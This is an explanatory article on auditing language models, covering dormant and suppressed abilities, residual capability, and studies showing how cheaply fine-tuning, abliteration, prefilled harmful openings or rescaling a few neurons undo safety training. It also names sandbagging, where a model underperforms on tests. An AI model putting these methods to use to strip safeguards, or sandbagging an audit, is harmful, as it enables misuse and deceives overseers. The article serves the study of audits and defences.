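# Auditing what a model does now and what fine-tuning could revive

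## What an audit looks at, and how a model changes after it

An AI audit is a structured examination of a model, by its developer or an outsider, to support a claim about its risks. The claim might be that a chatbot will not help anyone make a nerve agent or, more strongly, that it cannot. Auditors mostly work by sending the model prompts and judging its answers, so their findings describe the model at the time of the test. Models usually change afterward. Developers keep training them, customers adapt them, and anyone with the hardware can alter a model whose developer has published its files. Some of these changes bring out abilities that no test had shown, because an earlier step in development had suppressed the ability without removing most of what produces it. An auditor whose claim has to hold after release therefore needs to know which suppressed abilities the model still contains.

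### Weights, training and ways of taking things out

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for calculating with them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of the network, a "neuron", acts on a unit in the next layer. The US public radio station WYSU (2026) compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and nearly all of a model's parameters are weights.

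Activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations change with every word. Suppose a neuron has two incoming weights, 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 4 give it an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which many networks replace with zero, so the neuron passes nothing on. A model can therefore hold weights that have no effect on one set of prompts and a large effect on another, and a tester who tries only the first set will miss that effect.

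Weights get their values in training. In the first and by far the largest stage, pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. After "The capital of France is", for example, the adjustment makes "Paris" more probable. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, including any virology or chemistry the developer left in the text.

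Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiology images. Safety training is mostly fine-tuning in which the examples or rewards favour refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), a company's account of such training, gives an example. An analyst at a defence agency asks a model to summarise public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, presenting the request as a training exercise. The developer wants the model to answer the first request and refuse the second. But both draw on much the same chemistry, so a developer who wants the summary to be good has a reason to leave that knowledge in the model.

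Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, a square block of weights *W* with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product *BA* of two thin matrices, where *B* has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then calculates with *W* + *BA*, but training changes only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*, which is 0.4% of the number in *W*. The whole change fits in a small file that people can easily share.

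Pruning and unlearning are two further operations meant to remove something from a model. Pruning sets chosen weights, neurons or attention heads to zero (attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words bear on the current one). Engineers usually prune to make a model smaller and faster, but researchers also prune the parts that seem to matter most for an unwanted ability. In the toy neuron above, pruning the weight of −1 removes the second input's effect and leaves the weight of 2 unchanged. Unlearning is training or editing intended to make a model lose particular knowledge, whether or not it succeeds. For example, a developer might train a model until it does no better than guessing on questions about dangerous pathogens but still passes an ordinary biology exam. Bengio and colleagues write that such methods can make models substantially safer, but that researchers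 have so far found it hard to make the effect robust.

### What auditors test

The access auditors get, and what the law requires of them, depend on how a model is released. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) looked at how outsiders were examining the leading proprietary systems at the start of 2024. As far as was publicly known, auditors could send inputs and read outputs but had little else beyond some documentation. With that access, an auditor can run a fixed set of test questions and report a score, or search for prompts that draw out harmful answers. For example, an auditor might write two hundred requests about dangerous chemistry, reword each one several ways, and have a specialist mark every reply as a refusal, a harmless answer or real help.

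Testing a model's responses to prompts is useful, and for a model that nobody will ever alter, it may be most of what is needed. Casper and colleagues object to relying on it alone for several reasons. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to behave well on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Models can also have dormant abilities, which fine-tuning brings out but ordinary prompts do not, and an auditor who cannot fine-tune the model cannot look for them.

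The last complaint depends on the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A correct, detailed answer is evidence of both. A refusal is evidence only of propensity under that prompt, since the model may still be able to answer. A wrong answer is harder to interpret than either, because the model may lack the knowledge, the prompt may be poor, or the model may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

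Tests of GLM-5.3 measured capability and propensity separately. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the AI company Anthropic found in September that the model could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, which is a measure of capability. In a different set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers had removed its safety restrictions. This second result measures propensity and does not by itself establish that the help was any good, because a model can comply with a request without knowing enough to answer it well.

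### Who changes a model afterwards

The developer is usually the first to change a model after an audit. Companies fine-tune released models to keep them current and improve them at particular jobs, and abilities build up over successive rounds. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities, and Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. An audit of the company's previous model would have been a poor guide to this one, but in this case Z.ai knew about the change and could test again.

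Customers are a harder case because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer gets an altered version to use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten adversarially designed examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI never published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training, so a customer can weaken it unintentionally.

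OpenAI is now closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* schedule, it has closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before 7 May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Elsewhere the business is growing. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service on which customers write their own training procedure and the company supplies the chips. It offers open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights for public download, with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

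Once a model's weights are open, the third group, anyone at all, can change it. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall such a release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies survive on other sites and private disks, and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix. Altering a copy is also cheap. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA and less than $200 of computing to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, one of several such results that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists. A newer method, "abliteration", edits the weights without fine-tuning so that the model largely stops refusing.

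Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In May, WYSU put the number of abliterated models alone at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024.

A more careful count, , comes out higher because it covers more.

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original modified models, and 8,164 were compressed copies that other people had made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. The rest were training datasets and blends of models. People uploaded about 89 new originals a month until an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month after that.

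These figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Uploaders write their own tags, and 10a Labs had a language model sort the repositories without people checking its accuracy. Many of the models are also small, with 41% of the entries at 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the totals are a poor measure of how much dangerous ability is in circulation. They do show that people routinely modify models after release. These modifications mostly removed refusals, and the models had already learned most of what they could do afterward.

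### Two models with the same test record

Suppose an audit team asks two models, A and B, for a dangerous laboratory procedure in every wording it can think of. Both models refuse every time, so they appear equally safe.

However, the developer of A pretrained it on text that covered the subject and then trained it to refuse, while the developer of B removed that text before pretraining and then added the same refusal training. Somebody then fine-tunes both models on the same 50 examples of helpful answers. A begins to comply and answers correctly, even on steps that none of the examples mentioned. B may well stop refusing too, but it still cannot do the task, and its answers are fluent but wrong.

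Models A and B are invented, but published work describes similar cases. For A, *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, for the finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards in minutes. For B, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those abilities through fine-tuning as the post-training methods used for comparison did. That is a large difference, but someone with enough data and computing power might still teach B the subject from the beginning, as they might any other model.

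B's failure is also less conclusive than A's success. If fine-tuning on 50 examples produces competent answers that go well beyond those examples, most of the competence must already have been in the model. If it produces nonsense, the knowledge may be absent, or the examples or the training run may have been bad. The auditor has to find measurements that separate A from B before release, and work out how much each one shows about what someone with a larger budget could do.

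## Active, dormant, suppressed and absent: four conditions of an ability

Models A and B had the same test results, but only A had learned the subject. Saying that a model "can" or "cannot" do something is too coarse for such cases, because an ability can be in any of four conditions. It is active if the tests show it. It is dormant if the weights support it but no test input triggers it, and suppressed if something in the model blocks or outcompetes it even when an input calls for it. It is absent if little in the weights supports it.

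If a model translates every Welsh sentence an auditor sends, its ability to translate Welsh is active. If the auditor had tested the same model only in English and French, the ability would have been dormant in that audit. A second model was pretrained on just as much Welsh, but its developer then trained it to reply that it can't translate the language, so its ability is suppressed. A third model gives the same reply, but it was never trained on any Welsh, so the reply is true and the ability is absent. These conditions differ in what somebody would have to do to get a translation. A dormant ability needs a different input, a suppressed one usually needs a change to the model that weakens whatever is blocking it, and an absent one needs training on Welsh.

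The boundaries between these conditions are blurry. The second model might still translate Welsh that appears in a crossword clue, in which case its ability is suppressed on plain requests and active on crosswords. Absence is also a matter of degree. A model that can translate Breton, a related language, has some of what it needs to translate Welsh, and would learn to do so faster than a model that can translate only Chinese.

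A model can have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. For part of the training, ordinary prompts failed, but the researchers could get the right picture by altering the numbers inside the network. The model had learned to combine size and colour before a prompt could make it do so. These were toy models drawing pictures 32 pixels wide, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that large models show the same pattern. As an example, they cite language models that did badly on several tasks in a large benchmark until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step.

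### Inactive on which inputs?

Auditors with access to the weights can also check which parts of a model are active. Active structure means the weights and internal computations that affect outputs on the tested inputs. Latent structure means those that have little effect on these outputs but could affect outputs on other inputs or after further training.

For single neurons there is a standard measure, the dormancy score, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for game-playing agents. It divides a neuron's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer:

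$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>(x)* is the activation of neuron *i* on input *x*, *H* is the number of neurons in the layer, and *D* is the collection of inputs. A neuron with average activity scores 1. A neuron counts as dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Sokar and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1, and mostly used 0.1 when training their agents.

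The toy neuron from the previous section has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and outputs zero whenever the weighted sum is negative. Suppose an audit uses four prompts that give it the input pairs (1, 4), (2, 5), (1, 3) and (3, 5.8). It outputs 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, a mean of 0.05. Four prompts from outside the audit give it (3, 4), (4, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3), and it outputs 2, 6, 5 and 1, a mean of 3.5. The scores for this neuron and three invented neighbours in its layer are as follows.

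| Neuron | Mean on audit prompts | Score | Mean on other prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 (the toy neuron) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3.50 | 1.75 |
| Layer average | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.1, neuron 4 is dormant on the audit's prompts but is the most active neuron in its layer on the other prompts, even though the weights are the same. At 0.025 it isn't dormant on either set, so whether it counts as dormant depends on the threshold as well as the prompts.

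*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes an attention head in Meta's Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on computer code from GitHub. On prose, the head puts nearly all its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which carries almost no information, so the head adds almost nothing to the model's calculation. Setting its output to zero barely affected the model's predictions on Wikipedia text but made its predictions on code much worse. An auditor who removed the head and tested the model only on prose could therefore miss the damage to its predictions on code.

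How much text an auditor runs also matters, because an average can hide rare activity. A neuron that outputs 6 on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.006, which in a layer averaging 1.5 gives a score of only 0.004, even though that one prompt may be the dangerous one. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test and calls a neuron dead only if it never fires during a training step of just over a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Even by this test, more than 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended setting of a penalty that pushes activations toward zero. An audit with 2,000 prompts of 200 tokens each covers 400,000 tokens, less than half as much text. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers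 train to sort a model's activations into readable features. Counts from a single batch of text often mark rare features as dead.

The obvious remedy is to measure activity separately for each subject. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) does this for each neuron. When its pilot experiment used full multiple-choice questions, the model's internal state at the last token reflected the answer letter it was about to give more than the subject of the question, so the final experiments left out the answer choices.

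Some neurons, though, seem to do nothing on any input. *Aurora* (2026) looked for dead neurons in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, using four collections of text (two from the web, one of code and one of mathematics). About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons were dead on each collection, and more than 99% of these were dead on all four. The paper describes this check as preliminary, and four collections can't cover every possible input. Still, the result is decent evidence that about 1% of the model's neurons are wasted, probably as a side effect of the training method.

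The verdict also depends on which signal the auditor measures. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores for identifying inactive attention heads across 14 language models. Zeroing more than 12% of the heads on average, chosen separately for each input, kept accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. But different scores picked different heads. Even for the two scores that agreed most, only 58% of the heads picked by either were picked by both.

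This doesn't make dormant neurons a good place to look for hidden abilities. When Sokar and colleagues removed the dormant neurons from their agents, performance did not change, and a network with many of them learned a new task worse than a freshly initialised one, so dormancy in those agents was mostly lost capacity. Fine-tuning can still change a neuron with a low score, however. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He and Liu, 2025) points out that a neuron with an output near zero can still have a gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts each weight. The paper treats a neuron as out of use only if both its output and its gradient are near zero. The gradient also depends on the inputs. The toy neuron has no gradient on prompts where its sum is negative, so training on those prompts leaves its weights unchanged, while training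 on the others can change them.

### Models that use a few of their weights at a time

Many of the largest open-weight models are designed to leave most of their weights unused for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers therefore quote two sizes. Total parameters are all the numbers in the file, and active parameters are those the model uses for one token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). Franzen (2026) describes a larger model, Mistral Large 4, in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. It has one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, so it uses about 5% of them for any one token. Its weights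 have been public since late October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate one model's total and active parameters. The model has 23 expert layers, each with 128 routed experts of about 9.98 million parameters and one shared expert of about 19.96 million. Each token uses the shared expert and six routed experts chosen by the router. In millions, the experts therefore hold (128 × 9.98 + 19.96) × 23 ≈ 29,834 parameters, of which (6 × 9.98 + 19.96) × 23 ≈ 1,836 are active. Attention and other parts bring the totals to 31.75 billion parameters, with 3.31 billion active. The active count depends partly on what is included, since adding the table that turns input words into numbers raises it to 3.75 billion.

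The gap between a model's total and active parameters can grow without any change in the amount of calculation per token. A.X K2, a Korean model, has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor. It has 688 billion parameters in total, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the active count at 33 billion, the same as its predecessor's.

An audit of such a model can use far more than the 5% of parameters active for any one token, because it runs many tokens. In Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the router picks 16 of 896 routed experts for each token (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026). If it spread the work evenly, each expert in a layer would handle one token in 56, and the chance that a given expert handled none of 500 tokens would be (55/56)<sup>500</sup>, or about 1 in 8,000. Real routers are less even, and an expert that mostly handles Tibetan, for example, might well go unused in a long audit in English.

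The little evidence there is suggests broad use. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded which experts the router chose in Mixtral, which has 8 in each of its 32 layers, or 256 in all. For ten harmless prompts, it took 209 experts to account for 90% of the work. Ten harmful prompts gave almost the same figure, 208, and used mostly the same experts. No separate block of weights in this model seems to be reserved for harmful requests, though twenty prompts are far too few to rule one out.

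### An intact circuit that gives the wrong answer

Confirming that the parts that produce an ability are still in a model doesn't show what they do. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model with 144 attention heads. Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the right name is Anna. They traced the task to a circuit, a set of components that work together, made up of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that Tom has already appeared twice, and others, the Name Movers, copy the remaining name into the output.

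Faumi and Sumanathilaka pruned the 30% of neurons with the smallest incoming weights and left all the attention heads intact, including the 26 in the circuit. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, on a task where chance is 50%. Before the pruning, the Name Mover heads added 3.576 to the right name's lead over the wrong one. Afterwards, they reduced it by 1.102, and one of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the right one. The heads still copied names, but they no longer received information from the pruned neurons that they needed to find the right name.

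The pruned model did worse than models that had lost the circuit's key heads. When the researchers pruned half of all the attention heads by the same small-weights rule, this removed the Name Movers, and accuracy was 45.7%, close to guessing. Perplexity, a common general check that measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, would not have revealed the difference either. It rose from 11.5 to 74.6 in the model with reversed heads and to 140.1 in a variant that had lost 30% of its attention heads at random, although that variant got 36.4% of the names right.

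The ability is clearly not active, but it looks more suppressed than absent. The model is right on only about 18% of the sentences, while a model with no information about the right name would score about 50%. Always choosing the opposite of its answer would be right about 82% of the time, so the model still distinguishes the two names. Evidence from other pruned models also suggests that pruning can demote a right answer without deleting it. A simpler explanation is that the damaged model just tends to repeat whichever name has appeared most often. Further training might have helped to decide between the two explanations, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did none.

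Their study also covers only one model with 117 million parameters, 300 artificial sentences and a single random seed, and larger models may have more backup parts. The paper attributes the damage to removing the largest neurons, but its method removes those with the smallest incoming weights. Still, one clear case is enough to show that an inventory of parts can mislead.

A correct account of what a component does may hold only for the kind of inputs researchers used to develop it. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied neurons whose activity predicts that a model is about to make something up. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions scored 0.783 in the subject used to select the neurons and 0.563 in a different subject, such as when neurons selected on law were tested on finance.

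### Residual capability

Since neither silence nor an intact part settles the matter, an auditor who wants to know what a disabled ability could become has to define that directly. Residual capability is the best performance that the ability can reach again within a stated modification budget. The budget covers the data, training steps, trainable parameters, computing power and skill available to whoever changes the model. In notation, for a model *M* and a task *T*:

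$$R_T(M; B, E) = \max_{u \in B,\; e \in E} S_T\big(u(M), e\big)$$

*B* is the set of modifications that the budget allows, including leaving the model as it is, and *u(M)* is the model after modification *u*. *E* is the set of prompts and tools the tester may use. *S<sub>T</sub>* is the score on test questions not in the training examples. A bigger budget can never lower *R*, because every modification that was possible before remains possible. Since nobody can try everything in *B*, the best measured score is only a lower bound on *R*.

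Suppose a model scores 25% on a four-choice exam, the score expected from guessing, and 80% after fine-tuning on one example. As with model A, the training data can't account for so many new correct answers, so the ability was suppressed. The test questions have to be new, because if the exam consisted only of the question in the training example, a model that knew nothing could also go from failure to a perfect score. If putting the example in the prompt had raised the score to 80% without any change to the weights, *R* would be 80% with a modification budget of zero, and the ability would have been dormant in any audit that used prompts without the example.

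Now suppose another model needs a million examples to reach 80%. Its residual capability is about 25% on a budget of 50 examples and 80% on a budget of a million. Neither figure shows whether the model once had the ability, because that much data might teach even model B. To find out, the auditor has to compare it with a reference model, *M*<sub>0</sub>, which never learned the subject but is otherwise comparable, and look at the difference *R<sub>T</sub>(M; B, E) − R<sub>T</sub>(M<sub>0</sub>; B, E)*. If the reference model also needs about a million examples, the ability was absent. If it needs a hundred million, much of the ability was present. Excess description length, which measures in bits what a model absorbs in training, is another way to make this comparison. The difference explains where the performance came from, but a risk assessment needs *R* itself, because somebody with a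 million good examples can build the ability either way.

What a model can do also depends on its tools. A model that fails at multiplying twelve-digit numbers may get every one right with a calculator, without any change to its weights. The weights support the skill of using a calculator, and the calculator does the multiplication. With the calculator in *E*, *R* is close to 100% on a fine-tuning budget of zero; without it, *R* may stay low even after a fair amount of fine-tuning. Both measurements are sound, but the first is of a system and the second is of the model alone. The choice matters for unlearning, because a developer might remove facts about a pathogen from the weights of a model that can still look them up online. If a model will have web access in use, the auditor should include web search in *E*.

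## How safety training suppresses behaviour without removing the ability

Developers suppress abilities in released models mainly through safety training, which leaves much of each ability in place. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model on example refusals to reduce a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the refusal. As *p* rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.01, and the adjustments to the model go from large to almost none. The loss doesn't depend on whether the model could still answer the request, so once refusals are nearly certain, more training of this kind does little to the knowledge behind the answer.

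### A thin change over an intact ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of what fine-tuning leaves in place. They used small models trained on known tasks so that they could check what had changed inside. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often certain letters occur in a string, in some versions almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, and in some runs every training string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore keep counting *a*s and add one. If *f* is the original ability, the fine-tuned model calculates *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g*, which the researchers call a wrapper, adds one.

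The fine-tuned model's answers suggested it could no longer count *a*s. But pruning only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and made the model worse at counting *b*s. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could still read off the number of *a*s. The researchers also retrained the model on its original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning, and its accuracy became perfect after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had started out counting *b*s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. When the original training had included plenty of *b*s, the ability to count *a*s came back within 100 to 1,000 steps.

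A second experiment was closer to safety training. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. As a control, they trained another model on stories without twists. They then taught both kinds of model to write twists and had a classifier check the stories. The table compares the control with a suppressed model that started from the same score.

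| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained not to write them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist in its first training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The two models looked the same before the extra training and about the same after 3,000 steps, and differed only in the measurements in between. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories. However, the models' prediction errors on stories with twists also support a difference, since the suppressed models' errors fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

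Fine-tuning sometimes changes the model more deeply. At the higher learning rate, the probes recovered less of the original ability when the fine-tuning data allowed the add-one shortcut. These are also toy models, and learning to count a different letter is quite different from learning to refuse.

### Working around the harmful parts

Developers often train on preferences as well as on model answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they supply pairs of replies, and training makes the better reply of each pair more probable and the worse one less so, relative to a frozen copy of the model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, less likely to produce insults and obscenities. Its average score on an automatic toxicity scale fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They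 then looked for what had changed in the network's MLP layers, which hold most of its neurons. The output of such a layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where *x* is the layer's input. The key *k<sub>i</sub>* contains neuron *i*'s incoming weights and determines when it fires, and the function σ turns negative sums into roughly zero. The value *v<sub>i</sub>* contains the outgoing weights, which the neuron adds to the model's calculation when it does fire. Some of the values made swear words and insults more probable.

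DPO barely changed the weights of these toxic neurons or the rest of the model. The cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 (1 means that they point in the same direction). But the toxic neurons fired less, because many small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in their input. For example, the toy neuron from the first section has the key (2, −1), so an input of (3, 4) gives it an activation of 2. If earlier layers shift the input to (2.1, 4), the activation drops to 0.2, although the neuron's weights haven't changed.

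Multiplying the toy neuron's key by ten undoes the effect, bringing the activation back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to just seven toxic neurons, with no further training, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it had started. The model predicted ordinary text just as well as before.

This is strong evidence that DPO had left the toxic components usable, but weaker evidence that it worked by quieting them. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim directly. In the pre-DPO versions of four models, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, but only 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model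 away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a small net reduction.

Yang and colleagues' result changes the explanation more than the conclusion, since the outgoing weights in their models had also barely moved (a cosine similarity of 0.99). Jain and colleagues could locate and prune the wrappers they found in a handful of neurons, but DPO spreads its changes through the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that it does so because it penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions, which ordinary fine-tuning does not. This spread makes auditing harder, because there may be no small part of the model that an auditor could identify as the safeguard and inspect.

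### Safety in the first few words

Safety training also has little effect on much of a model's output. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave safety-trained models and versions without safety training the same 330 harmful requests, each with a prewritten harmful answer, and compared their predictions for each token of the answers. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later on. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote its own answers, 96.1% of them began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

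Once a reply has opened with a refusal, even a model with no safety training tends to continue it harmlessly. The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The first few words of a reply therefore account for most of the difference a tester sees between models with and without safety training.

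The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is the probability of its first token times that of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose a model has a 0.001 probability of producing the first token of a harmful answer and, given that token, a 0.9 probability of producing the rest. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and a tester who sends the request a hundred times will probably never see it. But if something other than the model supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.9. Ordinary training methods do little to lower this second probability. People who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse halfway through a sentence. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, so once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, it rarely scores the later part of a harmful answer.

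Qi and colleagues tested the second factor by supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat then produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. They also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, which changed the first few tokens of its answers most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

One remedy is to train the model to recover after it starts a harmful reply. The researchers made 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off into a refusal, and fine-tuned the model on these together with ordinary instructions. When the first five tokens of a reply were supplied, the share of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo this safeguard, though in several cases less completely than without the recovery training. Limiting how far fine-tuning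 can shift the model's predictions for the first five tokens worked better against this. With that limit, the share of harmful answers after training on 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. A company that runs fine-tuning on its own machines can impose this limit on customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

How shallow the safeguard is depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens throughout a reply. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression in three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. A model with a shallow safeguard can still recognise harmful text later in its reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through harmful replies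 and read the model's activations there. The further into the reply they inserted it, the more clearly the activations distinguished harmful text from harmless text. The model's training had not connected this information to a refusal so late in a reply.

### How little training undoes it

The ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned earlier comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). For the smaller Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples meant five training steps. The researchers also fine-tuned both models on popular datasets not designed to be harmful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's reply the worst possible rating. The starting figures vary because each dataset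 came with its own standing instructions to the model.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

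The test requests covered 11 categories of harm, so nearly all of the content of the answers must already have been in the models, as with model A. Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened safety less, but this effect matters more for ordinary customers, who have no reason to expect it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget part of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may compete with it. Higher learning rates and smaller batches weakened safety further.

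Mixing refusals into the training data helped only partly. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 refusals to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

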